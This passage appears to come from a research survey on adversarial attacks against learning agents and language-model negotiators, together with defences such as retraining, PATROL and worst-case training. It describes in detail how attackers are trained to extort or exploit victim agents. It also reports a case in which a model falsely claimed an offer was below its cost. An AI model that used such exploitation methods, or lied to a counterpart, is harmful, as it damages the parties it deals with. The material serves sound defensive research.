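| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 | 1 |

Chicken is the only game in which the victim's loss looks like a sensible response to a threat. The attacker started driving straight early in training, and the victim learned to swerve for a payoff of 1 because it would have lost 5 in a crash.

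The attacker scored higher in the prisoner's dilemma than extortion can explain. With these payoffs (4 for a lone defector, otherwise 3, 1 and 0 as before), an attacker can't get more than 3.67 from a victim that insists on at least 1. This victim kept cooperating with an attacker that almost always defected, although the victim would have earned ten times as much by defecting. It may have got stuck because a learner that has almost stopped defecting gets little evidence of what defection would yield. In matching pennies, the attacker matched heads and tails equally often and almost never missed, so the victim's choices must have been predictable.

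In the stag hunt, the players do best if both hunt the stag, but ordinary learners usually ended up hunting hares. The attacker, trained only on its own reward, tripled both its own reward and the victim's. An attacker trained this way has reason to steer a learning victim towards cooperation when it can share the benefit.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the attack worked equally well against victims that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. However, Garcia Segura and colleagues adjusted the attacker's training settings for each game and sometimes for each victim, and they lowered the victims' learning rate to keep training stable. Gemma 2 2B is also far weaker than the models that companies now deploy as agents, so these scores provide little evidence of how well the attack would work on a current model.

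A victim can also adapt without changing its weights. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against randomly generated opponents. It learned to work out from the first rounds what kind of opponent it faced, then switch to the best reply. They then froze this network's weights and trained a second network against it, which learned to extort the first to maximise its own reward.

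Weis and colleagues ran the same kind of attack as Gleave and colleagues, but their victim learns about its opponent during the game, so the attacker can make threats. Knowing that a victim's weights are frozen therefore isn't enough to tell whether it can be extorted. The result is relevant to language models because they also adapt to what is in their context, but the experiments used only small networks in one game.

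They then trained two of the extortionate networks against each other, and both became more cooperative. Sigmund and Nowak's stalemate depends on neither extortioner changing its strategy, but these networks were still learning, so each could push the other towards cooperation. Lu and colleagues had similarly found that two of their attackers, trained together, averaged −1.01 each, almost exactly the payoff from mutual cooperation.

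### A victim that varies without adapting

Guo and colleagues ran one test with a victim that had more than one policy. Before each game of Kick and Defend, the victim chose between two well-trained policies with equal probability. The gap attack won 80% of games and avoided losing in 81%, the same as against the ordinary victim.

This victim is called dynamic, but it chooses by coin toss, regardless of what the attacker has done. The toss can be treated as part of the game's starting state, which makes the victim a fixed policy. The test shows that one attacker can handle two victim policies, which matters to a developer who hopes to gain protection by rotating policies. It provides no evidence about learning, because this victim would toss the same coin however often it lost, and it couldn't give in to a threat either.

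### How to test whether fixed-victim results carry over

An experiment could make three versions of one trained victim. The first would have a fixed policy and no memory between games, the second would have frozen weights but remember earlier games, and the third would keep updating its weights. Researchers would train one set of attackers against the first version and test them against all three. If the attacks kept working against the two versions that can adapt, the results for fixed victims would carry over to adaptive ones. If the attacks became less effective, the number of games this took would show how long a deployed system remains exposed.

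A second set of attackers would train against the adapting versions of the victims to show how much shaping adds. Their advantage may depend on how much they train, so the experiment should limit the number of complete learning runs they train on. It should also test them on victims whose learning rule differs from the one used in training, including one victim that is willing to refuse even when refusing lowers its own reward.

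The games should include a zero-sum game and a repeated ultimatum game. Shaping that works in both probably exploits the way the victim learns, while shaping that works only in the ultimatum game suggests that the attacker is using a threat. Researchers could check this by measuring the victim's regret against the attacker's final policy. A victim that gives in to Press and Dyson's extortioner has no regret, because cooperating is its best reply. The Gemma victim in the prisoner's dilemma was giving up about 0.9 in payoff per round.

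## When a loss shows a flaw in the victim

In the prisoner's dilemma, the victim that gives in to extortion and the Gemma victim both earned less than they would have through mutual cooperation, but only the Gemma victim could have done better against its opponent. A developer who knows only that a victim lost can't tell these two cases apart.

In a zero-sum game, the size of the loss can settle the matter, because an optimal policy would have earned at least the value of the game, $v$. The victim's regret is therefore at least the shortfall:

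$$\max_{\pi_V'} U_V(\pi_A, \pi_V') - U_V(\pi_A, \pi_V) \;\ge\; v - U_V(\pi_A, \pi_V)$$

In matching pennies, the Gemma victim averaged −0.99 per round when it could have secured 0, so its play had a flaw that lowered its average payoff by at least 0.99. This conclusion doesn't depend on knowing how the attacker won.

The inequality also holds in a general-sum game if the victim's security level replaces $v$, but it is often too weak to show a flaw. In the four-action game, the victim's security level is −3, which is also its lowest possible payoff, so a fall from 4 to −2 doesn't prove a flaw.

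### Three sources of loss

A loss in a general-sum game can come from a mistake, from the rules, or from exposure. The victim made a mistake if it had a better option against the attacker that would not have lowered its payoff with ordinary partners. The loss comes from the rules if the attacker can impose it whatever the victim does. It comes from exposure if the victim could have avoided it only by accepting a lower payoff with ordinary partners.

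Regret identifies losses that come from the rules, because it is zero when no other policy would have helped, as with the attacker that collected no coins in the experiments of Lauffer and colleagues. To separate mistakes from exposure, we can measure regret again but consider only policies that do at least as well as the victim with an ordinary partner $\pi_P$:

$$\max_{\pi_V'} U_V(\pi_A, \pi_V') - U_V(\pi_A, \pi_V) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_V(\pi_P, \pi_V') \ge U_V(\pi_P, \pi_V)$$

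The result is the part of the regret that comes from mistakes, and the rest is exposure. Against Spoil, a victim that plays L has a regret of 3 because it didn't play R. But R earns 2 less than L against a partner that plays Share, so even a small chance of playing R violates the condition, and the whole regret of 3 is therefore exposure.

| Attacker's action against L | Victim's reward | Regret | Part due to mistakes | Source of the loss |
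|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoil | −2 | 3 | 0 | Exposure |
| Wreck | −3 | 0 | 0 | Rules |

In a longer game, the victim can watch how its partner behaves, so much of the loss that would otherwise count as exposure counts as a mistake. Suppose a victim always cooperates in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, while the attacker always defects. With the payoffs used by Press and Dyson, the victim earns 0 and could have earned 100 by defecting throughout. Suppose also that an ordinary partner cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for good. Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation both earn 300 with that partner, but tit-for-tat earns 99 against the attacker. The victim therefore lost 99 points through its mistake. The remaining point is exposure, because the victim has to cooperate in the first round to keep an ordinary partner cooperating.

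The split depends on which partners the developer considers ordinary. Regret also doesn't prove that a player lost. In matching pennies, a player who chooses at random breaks even on average against an opponent that always plays heads, but has regret because it could have won every round.

### What a masked victim reveals

Measuring the victim's regret exactly requires finding the best possible reply to the attacker, which training may not find. But if another policy earns more than the victim against the same attacker, the difference is a lower bound on the victim's regret. The regret-based attack of Lauffer and colleagues trains such a policy alongside the attacker.

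Masking provides another one without further training. A victim that can't see its opponent plays as the original victim could have played by ignoring part of its input. Guo and colleagues repeated the masking test of Gleave and colleagues in all five of their games, setting the part of the victim's input that describes the attacker to zero. Against the gap attack, the results were:

| Game | Victim's wins, normal → masked | Victim's wins and draws, normal → masked |
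|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 26% → 98% | 26% → 98% |
| Kick and Defend | 14% → 94% | 14% → 94% |
| Sumo, humanoids | 22% → 25% | 53% → 67% |
| Sumo, ants | 15% → 13% | 86% → 87% |
| StarCraft II | 1% → 4% | 2% → 24% |

In You Shall Not Pass, the runner's average end-of-game score rises from −480 to +960, so its regret was at least 1,440 out of a possible 2,000. In Kick and Defend, the same calculation gives a regret of at least 1,600. These bounds would hold even if the games were far from zero-sum.

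Retraining the runner shows that it made a mistake in the sense defined above. Masking alone doesn't show this, since a masked runner does worse against ordinary blockers. After Guo and colleagues retrained the runner against the attack, it won 93% of games against the attacker and 59% against an ordinary blocker, compared with 60% before retraining. The original runner could therefore have avoided most of its losses to the attacker while doing almost as well against the ordinary blocker.

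In humanoid Sumo, the masked victim avoided defeat more often, by 14 percentage points, but nearly all of that improvement came from turning defeats into draws, which carry the same penalty in Sumo. Its average score rose only from −560 to −500.

### The jump out of the ring

In ant Sumo, the gap attackers avoided losing in about 88% of games, mostly by jumping out of the ring before touching the victim, which counts as a draw.

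The attacker scores −1,000 for either a draw or a loss, so an attacker that maximizes only its own score gains nothing by jumping to turn a loss into a draw. For an attacker that maximizes its score minus the victim's, the same jump raises that gap from −2,000 to 0.

The win and draw rates from the masking test allow us to calculate average end-of-game scores against the normal victim:

| Attack | Attacker wins | Draws | Victim wins | Attacker's score | Victim's score | Gap |
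|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attack | 9% | 34% | 57% | −820 | +140 | −960 |
| Gap attack | 14% | 71% | 15% | −720 | −700 | −20 |

The attackers' scores differ by only 100 points, but the victim scores 840 points lower against the gap attack. The victim's non-loss rate understates this damage because it falls only from 91% to 86%. Another table in the supplement gives a non-loss rate of 97% against the gap attack, but the victim's win rate is 15% in both tables, so its average score is the same.

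Guo and colleagues give three reasons for blaming the rule. First, masking made almost no difference, as expected if the attack doesn't depend on how the victim reacts to seeing the attacker. Second, the attack worked almost equally well on a different agent. The strongest attacker avoided losing in 89% of games against the victim it trained against and 88% against the second agent. Switching to a second agent lowered the figure from 91% to 70% in Kick and Defend, and from 94% to 82% in humanoid Sumo. Third, retraining hardly changed the victim's results, whatever share of the training games included the attacker.

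The masking result is weaker evidence than it seems. Against the earlier attack, masking reduced the ant's wins from 57% to 37%, so the masked ant was a worse player. Masking could have removed a mistake while doing other damage that hid the benefit. The retraining result has a different problem, which is that the victim's non-loss rate had almost no room to improve if it was already 97%.

The victim's only possible defence under this rule is to touch the attacker before the attacker falls, because the fall then no longer counts as a draw. A researcher could freeze the attacker's policy and train a new ant solely to win against it. If the new ant also won only about 15% of games, the rule would account for nearly all of the loss. If it won far more often, the original victim was too slow to reach the attacker.

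Guo and colleagues call the rule unfair, but either player can use it to impose a loss of 1,000 on the other by accepting the same loss, much like Wreck in the four-action game. If no ant can reach the attacker in time, retraining the victim would be futile, and the remedy is to change the rule, for example so that any player that leaves the ring loses.

### A stronger opponent in StarCraft II

Masking raised the StarCraft II victim's non-loss rate from 2% to 24%, but it still lost 76% of games. Guo and colleagues suggest that their attacker may have won by playing better rather than by confusing the victim with strange behaviour. Against the earlier attack, masking raised the victim's win rate from 18% to 65%, so a masked victim can play well enough to beat some opponents.

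A further test in the supplement supports this explanation. Guo and colleagues trained attackers against mediocre agents, which won an average of 18% of games against the well-trained victims. In StarCraft II, these attackers won 98% of games against the mediocre agent and 90% against the well-trained victim, as a generally strong player would. But in You Shall Not Pass, attackers trained against a mediocre runner also won 77% of games against the well-trained runner, and masking shows that the runner reacts badly to what it sees. Agents with similar training can share a flaw, so an attacker's success against a new victim doesn't rule out a flaw in that victim.

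They also compared the activity inside the victim's network during games against the two attacks. The patterns differed substantially in StarCraft II, which they interpret as a sign that the gap attack exploits a different and more threatening weakness. An opponent that simply played better would also put the victim in different situations, so the comparison doesn't show whether the attack exploits a weakness or is just the stronger player.

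The victim's original losses were mostly mistakes. After retraining, it avoided losing to the attacker in 89% of games. Even if all of those games were draws, its average result would be −0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with −0.97 before. Retraining also raised its win rate against an ordinary agent from 46% to 83%, so the mistakes seem to reflect weak play in general. A developer who found this problem should train the agent for longer before looking for a special defence against adversarial policies.

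### Deals that are worse than no deal

Bargaining provides a simpler test because the victim can always refuse. Negotiation researchers call the payoff from walking away a party's BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark for negotiating agents, explains that a rational negotiator shouldn't accept less. In a one-off deal, a victim that refuses losses does no worse with ordinary partners, since it can still accept every profitable offer. Accepting a loss is therefore a mistake whatever the attacker wants, and the regret is at least as large as the loss.

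Most of the language models that Wang, Politi and colleagues tested against profit-seeking attackers made this mistake. Some models also make it against opponents that weren't trained to exploit them. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues had copies of the same model bargain over a single item. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making offer 13 times in 270 negotiations, and the simulation blocked the trade each time. In one case, a buyer that valued the item at $41.40 tried to accept a price of $55.

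The model's written reasoning recommended rejection in 11 of the 13 cases. The answer format may have caused the errors, since it asked for the decision before the reasoning and the model may have chosen before doing the arithmetic. It made no such errors when it was given both sides' values, perhaps because the range of acceptable prices was then clear.

Miscalculation also explains most of the errors in the supply contracts examined in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). Liang and Xu told the agents not to accept a contract with a negative expected profit, but the weakest group of models still agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. In 109 of 138 such contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than its expected revenue, and in the rest the seller accepted less than its costs.

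Reasoning before answering seems to prevent many of these mistakes. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) found that in negotiations among several parties, Grok 4.1 Fast accepted less than its walk-away value at a rate of 45.9% without reasoning, but never did so with reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the rate was 67.8% without reasoning and 14.7% with it.

A test against weak opponents can also miss a serious flaw. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations between five older models, some of them over items that the seller valued more than the buyer did. In those negotiations, any deal leaves someone worse off. When OpenAI's o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. Sellers facing any other buyer did so in at most 0.4% on average. As a seller facing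 a copy of itself, o3 never accepted a loss.

A victim can also do badly without accepting a loss, and comparing it with a better policy then helps to reveal the mistake. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, the trained buyer captured about half of the available bargaining range against a seller that used threats and insults. That was more than three times as much as the most capable reasoning models captured against the same seller, so those models could have done much better.

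A player that believes what its partner says is vulnerable to false statements. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 was selling an item that cost it $22.40 and falsely told GPT-5.1 that an offer of $25 was below cost. GPT-5.1 inferred that the cost was probably somewhat above $25 and raised its offer to $26. The seller refused again, and the two sides lost a possible surplus of $4.20. A buyer that ignored every such statement would not be misled this way, but it would also learn nothing from honest sellers. Erdogan and colleagues caution that one conversation doesn't prove that the false claim changed the buyer's behaviour.

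### Whether cooperative training makes victims easier to exploit

Czempin and Gleave predict that victims from positive-sum games should be easier to exploit. This could mean that such victims have more to lose, because cooperation raises their normal reward further above what they can secure alone. That exposure would affect even a perfect player. The prediction could also mean, more contentiously, that learning to cooperate causes more mistakes.

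Lauffer and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Zero-sum self-play rewards a player for exploiting its opponent's weaknesses, which tends to repair them. In cooperative self-play, exploiting a partner's weakness lowers the shared reward, so both players learn to avoid situations that expose the weakness. Their cook trained by self-play, which scored almost nothing when its partner moved counterclockwise, fits this account. The loss also looks like a mistake, because the agents they trained for diversity did equally well with familiar and unfamiliar partners in the same kitchen.

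But the cook's problem was a rigid habit and had little to do with trust. It might have learned the same habit in any game where it practised only with copies of itself. Zero-sum self-play also leaves serious weaknesses, as the runner's losses show. These results come from different games with different scoring, so we can't tell which kind of training is worse by comparing the sizes of the losses.

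Results from language models give the prediction some support. Bergemann and colleagues attribute bad deals partly to training that rewards agreeableness. They saw a related problem when they used reinforcement learning to train smaller models to bargain. The models closed more deals but got a smaller share of the surplus, and the reward didn't help them tell a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance. Still, o3 resisted the pressure that GPT-4.1 gave in to, so any agreeableness o3 learned in training didn't make such mistakes inevitable.

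Other work suggests that agents can learn to cooperate and defend themselves. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) trained agents to steer other learners towards mutually beneficial outcomes and found that the trained agents resisted exploitation by more sophisticated learners. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) trained a cooperative policy and an adversarial one together, then chose between them by predicting how the other agent would respond. Its agents cooperated about as much as agents trained to be fully cooperative, and sometimes more. However, resisting another learner is easier than resisting an attacker that can practise without limit against a frozen copy of its victim.

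In experiments by Weis and colleagues, agents that trained against a varied pool of opponents learned to cooperate with each other, while agents without that variety ended in mutual defection. Cooperation required the ability to adapt to an opponent, but that ability also let an attacker extort a frozen agent. If the extorted agent is giving its best reply, its loss comes from exposure to extortion, not from a mistake. These results support the prediction in the first sense but not the second.

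To test the second sense, researchers would need to change the reward and nothing else. In the coin-collecting game, for example, matching colours could reward both players in one version, and reward one player and penalise the other in another. Researchers would train several victims on each version, with the same algorithm and number of games, and give every attacker the same amount of training. They would then compare the part of each victim's regret that comes from mistakes, divided by the range of possible rewards. Czempin and Gleave measured robustness by how long an attacker had to train before it succeeded, which would be a useful second measure.

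Half of the victims in each version should practise only with copies of themselves and half with a varied group of partners. If the cooperative victims made more mistakes only after practising with copies, narrow training would be the likely cause. If they also made more mistakes after practising with varied partners, the stronger form of the prediction would be right.

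## Whether victims can be made robust and still cooperate

If a victim loses because of a mistake, its developer can train it further. Exposure is harder to deal with, because protecting the victim from an attacker lowers its reward with honest partners. Some researchers accept this tradeoff, training the victim against the most harmful attacker they can find and trying to prove that its reward can't fall below some level. Others object that such a victim becomes too cautious with honest partners and is poorly prepared for attackers with goals other than harming it.

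The four-action game shows what they disagree about. If a developer thinks nobody would play Wreck and trains the victim for the worst of the other three actions, the victim will switch from L to R. The table gives the victim's reward with a partner that plays Share and against new attackers that are trained on each aim and can play Wreck again.

| Opponent | Victim always plays L | Victim always plays R |
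|---|---|---|
| Partner that plays Share | 4 | 2 |
| Own-gain attacker | 4 | 1 |
| Gap attacker | 0 | 1 |
| Rational-harm attacker | −2 | 1 |
| Harm-only attacker | −3 | −3 |

Switching to R helps against two of the attackers but halves the victim's reward with the partner. It also lowers the victim's reward by 3 against the own-gain attacker, which plays Share against L but Spoil against R.

### Retraining against a known attacker

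The simplest defence is to retrain the victim against the attack that beat it. Guo and colleagues retrained each of their victims, with half the games against the gap attacker and half against ordinary opponents. For comparison, they retrained other copies of the victims against the earlier attack by Gleave and colleagues. The table shows how often each victim avoided losing.

| Game | Not retrained, against gap attack | Retrained on gap attack, against gap attack | Retrained on gap attack, against earlier attack | Retrained on earlier attack, against gap attack | Retrained on earlier attack, against earlier attack |
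|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 14% | 68% | 66% | 35% | 73% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 26% | 93% | 94% | 86% | 91% |
| Sumo, humanoids | 53% | 90% | 82% | 71% | 80% |
| Sumo, ants | 86% | 98% | 91% | 91% | 93% |
| StarCraft II | 2% | 89% | 99% | 4% | 87% |

Victims retrained on the gap attack also held up well against the earlier attack, but retraining on the earlier attack often didn't protect them against the gap attack. In StarCraft II, it left the victim almost as vulnerable as before. Guo and colleagues recommend retraining on the stronger attack and expect the protection to cover weaker ones.

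The apparent improvement in ant Sumo is misleading, because the victim may already have won or tied 97% of its games before retraining. Guo and colleagues concluded that retraining could not protect the victim in this game.

Retraining did little harm to ordinary play. The victim's win rate against an ordinary opponent stayed at 12% in Kick and Defend and fell by one point in You Shall Not Pass. It rose from 75% to 81% in humanoid Sumo, from 34% to 41% in ant Sumo and from 46% to 83% in StarCraft II. The Kick and Defend result is weak evidence that retraining is harmless, because a kicker that scores in only 12% of games can't get much worse.

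Guo and colleagues varied the share of the victim's practice games that included the attacker from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten points. A higher share generally made the victim more robust but worse against ordinary opponents. In You Shall Not Pass and Kick and Defend, even 10% was enough to improve robustness. No single share was best for all the games, so a developer would have to search for the best share for each game.

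These results don't settle the dispute, for two reasons. The ordinary opponents were rivals, so the tests could not detect any loss of cooperation. The attackers had also trained against the victim as it was before retraining, but a real attacker could train against the new version.

### Why repeated retraining can go in circles

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) make the second objection in *PATROL*, although three of them had worked on the 2021 attack. They argue that a new attacker can easily get round a victim retrained against an old one, and they use matching pennies to show that repeated retraining doesn't necessarily help either.

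Suppose the victim in matching pennies wins 1 when the pennies match, loses 1 when they don't, and plays heads 60% of the time. The best attacker always plays tails, so the victim loses 0.2 per round on average. A victim retrained against this attacker learns to always play tails. The next attacker always plays heads, and the victim loses 1 every round, which is five times its worst-case loss before retraining. The next victim switches to heads, and the cycle continues without reaching the safe policy of choosing each side half the time.

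Guo and colleagues also ran ten rounds of this procedure in You Shall Not Pass, StarCraft II, a simulated game of Pong and a simple mathematical game. The policies did not settle in any of them.

### PATROL and the search for an equilibrium

PATROL is the defence they propose instead. It looks for a Nash equilibrium $(\pi_A^*, \pi_V^*)$ of a zero-sum game, where the victim's policy secures the value of the game against every attacker policy $\pi_A$:

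$$U_V(\pi_A, \pi_V^*) \ge U_V(\pi_A^*, \pi_V^*)$$

The right-hand side is the victim's guaranteed reward.

To find such a pair, the algorithm trains a small pool of policies for each player. In every round, it finds each policy's strongest opponent in the pool and uses PPO to improve the policy against that opponent. At the end, it keeps the strongest policy for each player. For any attacker and victim in the pool, one can compare the highest payoff that any victim in the pool gets against that attacker with the lowest payoff that victim gets against any attacker in the pool. The two payoffs should approach each other as training nears an equilibrium.

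Guo and colleagues prove that the method converges to an approximate equilibrium. The error depends on how accurately a neural network estimates the players' values, and it shrinks as the network is trained on more games. The proof requires zero-sum rewards, a smooth value function, learning rates within certain limits, and a pool large enough to contain the strongest possible opponent for the final policies.

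That last assumption is very demanding, and the experiments used only two policies per player. With one policy per player, the two numbers above would be equal from the start, because each policy would have only one opponent in the pool, which would therefore be its strongest. Equality therefore shows only that no policy in the pool can exploit the final policies, not that no policy at all can. The proof is a reason to expect the method to work, but it doesn't guarantee that the particular victims Guo and colleagues trained are robust.

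The experimental results are encouraging for contests. PATROL found the known equilibrium in all seven toy games. In Pong, StarCraft II and the robot games, new attackers trained with PPO never won more often against a PATROL victim than the victim's training opponent did, as expected near an equilibrium. The attackers generally did better against victims trained by self-play, although there was no clear difference in ant Sumo.

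PATROL's policies were also stronger in ordinary play. In Kick and Defend, a kicker released by Bansal and colleagues beat PATROL's goalkeeper in 12% of games and a self-play goalkeeper in 52%. The main drawback was computing time, about 1.8 times as much as for self-play. Robustness and ordinary strength plausibly go together here because a zero-sum game has no cooperative reward to give up.

A guaranteed reward may still be low. In You Shall Not Pass, PATROL's runner won only 24% of games against PATROL's blocker. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't promise a particular win rate, because the guaranteed level varies from game to game.

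Guo and colleagues tested the gap attack in a version of You Shall Not Pass with added intermediate rewards, which made it no longer zero-sum. The attackers won 71% of games against PATROL's runner and 77% against a self-play runner. When the victim was the blocker, the attackers won 23% against PATROL and 29% against self-play. Guo and colleagues take this as further support for their guarantee, but the guarantee doesn't cover games with these rewards, and a six-point advantage in one game is modest evidence that PATROL also works in such games.

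The theory fails when the players share more of the reward. Share and L form an equilibrium in the four-action game, but the victim's reward can fall from 4 to −3 if the attacker chooses Wreck. An equilibrium only ensures that the attacker can't gain by switching, so the attacker can still hurt the victim if it accepts a loss.

### Training with two learning speeds

Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by ignoring the attacker's reward. They define a victim's exploitability as the negative of its reward against the worst attacker, and train the victim to minimize it. In their model of partial control, the worst attacker chooses the other player's move with probability $\epsilon$, and that player otherwise behaves normally.

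The victim and the attacker train together, but the attacker learns much faster. By the time the victim has changed slightly, the attacker has nearly found its best reply to the new version. The victim therefore trains against something close to its current worst case, and is less likely to waste effort adapting to an attacker that is about to change. In Liu and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors example, four methods in which both players learned at the same speed left the victim exploitable. When the attacker instead gave its best reply to each small change in the victim, exploitability fell almost to zero.

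They prove that, after enough updates, the victim's average exploitability during training satisfies

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{Expl}(\pi_V^t) \le \min_{\pi_V} \mathrm{Expl}(\pi_V) + \delta$$

where $T$ is the number of updates and $\delta$ is the error the developer is willing to accept. The result concerns the average over training, so the algorithm picks its final victim at random from the versions it has produced.

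The game doesn't have to be zero-sum. The victim's rewards must lie between 0 and 1, but any bounded reward can be rescaled to fit. The other assumptions are stricter. Each policy must store a separate probability for every action in every state, as a table does, and the learner must know the exact direction of improvement. A neural network controlling a robot meets neither of these two conditions. The starting states must also adequately cover the states that matter later.

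The required learning rates are extremely small, proportional to $\delta^4$ for the attacker and $\delta^8$ for the victim. According to the formula in the proof, halving a small $\delta$ multiplies the number of updates needed by about a thousand. In practice, Liu and colleagues train both players with PPO and give the attacker a higher learning rate than the victim.

In RoboSumo, new attackers were trained against the finished victims, a test missing from the retraining experiments. The table shows the attacker's score, where 0.5 is an even match and lower is better for the victim.

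| Victim trained for | Attacker controls 30% of moves | 70% of moves | All moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 30% control | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 70% control | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Full control | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The victim trained against an attacker with full control held even the strongest attacker to an equal contest. When two robots have the same body and play under the same rules, no victim can guarantee a better result. Preparing for too strong an attacker also hurt the victim less than preparing for too weak an attacker. Against an attacker with 30% control, a victim trained for full control did only 0.06 worse than one trained for 30%. Against an attacker with full control, a victim trained for 30% did 0.21 worse than one trained for full control.

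The comparison doesn't include a normal opponent with no attack. It also comes from a contest, where there is no cooperation for caution to undermine. When there is a partner, the choice of $\epsilon$ can matter much more. In the four-action game without Wreck, for example, this defence would switch from L to R once $\epsilon$ passed 40%. The guarantee applies at any $\epsilon$, but it doesn't help the developer choose one.

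### What worst-case training costs a team

In *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, Kazari and Dán (2026) directly measure this loss of performance in cooperative teams where one agent may fail or be controlled by an attacker. They argue that a single policy optimised for the worst case is typically not the best one when every agent cooperates. It may also respond poorly to a faulty agent or an attacker with a different aim, because such agents can behave very differently from the most harmful one.

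They also raise two practical problems. The search for the worst attacker can get stuck on one that is only locally the worst. If the team practises against small variations of a single attacker, it may fail to recognise a different attacker and so miss even the minimum reward that worst-case training was meant to secure.

Their alternative, called BATPAL, trains a team against several attackers of different severity. They first measure how much damage each attacker does to a fixed reference team. If that team earns $U_{\max}$ with no attack and $U_{\min}$ under the worst one, an attacker that leaves it with $U$ has severity

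$$\frac{U_{\max} - U}{U_{\max} - U_{\min}}$$

The experiments divide this scale into four equal bands and train the most harmful attacker within each. The team trains both with and without these attackers. A separate network estimates from the play so far whether an attacker is present and which band it belongs to. The team's policy takes that estimate as an input, so it can cooperate fully until there are signs of an attacker.

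Kazari and Dán also prove an upper bound on the team's regret. If the team knows which band the attacker is in and plays the best worst-case policy for that band, its regret is at most a quarter of $U_{\max} - U_{\min}$ for the mildest band, half for the next, and so on. If the team plays a single policy against all attackers, the bound is the full $U_{\max} - U_{\min}$. The proof assumes that the agents can see the whole state.

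They compared BATPAL with ordinary training and with the method of Liu and colleagues. The scores below, which run from 0 to 1, are win rates in the StarCraft tasks and rescaled rewards in the other two. The attacker in the last three columns tried to minimise the team's reward, and none of the teams had trained against it.

| Task | Ordinary training, no attack | Liu and colleagues, no attack | BATPAL, no attack | Ordinary training, attacked | Liu and colleagues, attacked | BATPAL, attacked |
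|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, five agents | 0.97 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Spreading out, three agents | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| StarCraft, five agents | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| StarCraft, ten agents | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Worst-case training reduced cooperation somewhat in the foraging task but little or not at all in the other three. The scale exaggerates the loss in foraging because it covers only rewards between 0.4 and 0.74. In actual reward, the team trained with Liu and colleagues' method earned about 0.67 and the ordinary team about 0.73, a difference of roughly 8%. These results support the claim that worst-case training can reduce cooperation, but not that it usually does so by much.

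The evidence for overfitting is stronger. In foraging, the same worst-case team scored 0.68 against the attacker it had trained with but 0.24 against the new one, which was no better than a team with no defence. BATPAL did better against the new attacker but scored only 0.38 against the one the worst-case team had trained with. Training against a variety of attackers thus gave broader protection but weaker protection against a known attacker.

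Being able to recognise an attacker seems important for cooperation too. When Kazari and Dán removed the network that estimates who is attacking, the team's score without an attack fell from 1.00 to 0.81 in the spreading task. In the five-agent StarCraft task, the score without an attack hardly changed, but the score against the new attacker fell from 0.72 to 0.33.

Robust cooperation may be harder in a two-player game. In a team of five, four agents can continue the task if they learn to work around the fifth, but a victim in a two-player game has no other partner. All the agents in these tasks also share one reward, so an own-gain attacker would be a good team-mate. An attacker that could train without limit against a finished BATPAL team might learn to look harmless until the team could no longer respond.

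### Training against rational attackers

Lauffer and colleagues try to avoid excessive caution by training the victim against an adversary that meets their rationality constraint.

In the coin-collecting game, a victim trained with the constraint to minimise regret scored 0.84 against one of the rational attacks and 0.85 against the other. It scored 0.12 lower than the self-play victim against the basic attack, but 0.69 higher against the version that maximises regret. It also did far better than the victims trained without the constraint.

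These attackers learned by the same general method as the victim's training partner, so the test may favour the victim. The defence also does not protect against an attacker that collects no coins, so a developer who expects sabotage would have to prevent it another way, such as by replacing the partner.

The agents that did equally well with familiar and unfamiliar partners in the Cramped Room kitchen had trained for diversity, not against an attacker. Their result shows that such training is compatible with good cooperation, but not how much cooperation agents would lose by gaining the robustness measured in the coin game.

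Robustness sometimes lowers the victim's payoff. In the small cooperative game used earlier to explain the constraint, the safe policy, which plays A and B equally often, earns 0.5 with a partner that always plays C, whereas always playing A earns 1. Excluding sabotage removes one reason for caution, but the victim still has to deal with partners whose conventions differ from its own. If they play repeatedly, it can avoid most of the loss by observing which convention its partner follows.

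### Warnings for language-model agents

Wang and colleagues tried to defend the bargaining agents they had attacked by adding rules to their prompts, which takes much less compute than retraining. They drew each victim's rules from the games in which it had lost most. GPT-OSS-120B had been losing 25 per game in ultimatum bargaining, and with the rules it averaged a surplus of about 7.

Some of that improvement requires no skill at bargaining. A victim that refused every offer would get 0, 25 more than before. The average was positive, so the agent still made profitable deals. A deal creates a combined surplus of at most 40 for the two sides, so at least 17.5% of the games must have ended in a deal. An even split in every game would have given the victim 20, so it was either refusing many offers or still accepting poor ones.

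In a one-off deal with an honest partner, a victim gives up nothing by refusing to accept a loss, but it can give up gains by following a stricter rule. Suppose the victim refuses anything below 50 units and meets a partner willing to give it 45. The deal would have left the victim with a surplus of 15 and the partner with 25, but the victim refuses and both get nothing.

Wang and colleagues tested the rules mainly against the attacker that had caused the losses, so their results have the same weakness as the first retraining experiments. Rerunning the attacker's search against the protected agent could find a false claim or a form of pressure that the rules don't cover. The agent's average payoff against an attacker also doesn't show whether it has started to reject reasonable offers from other players.

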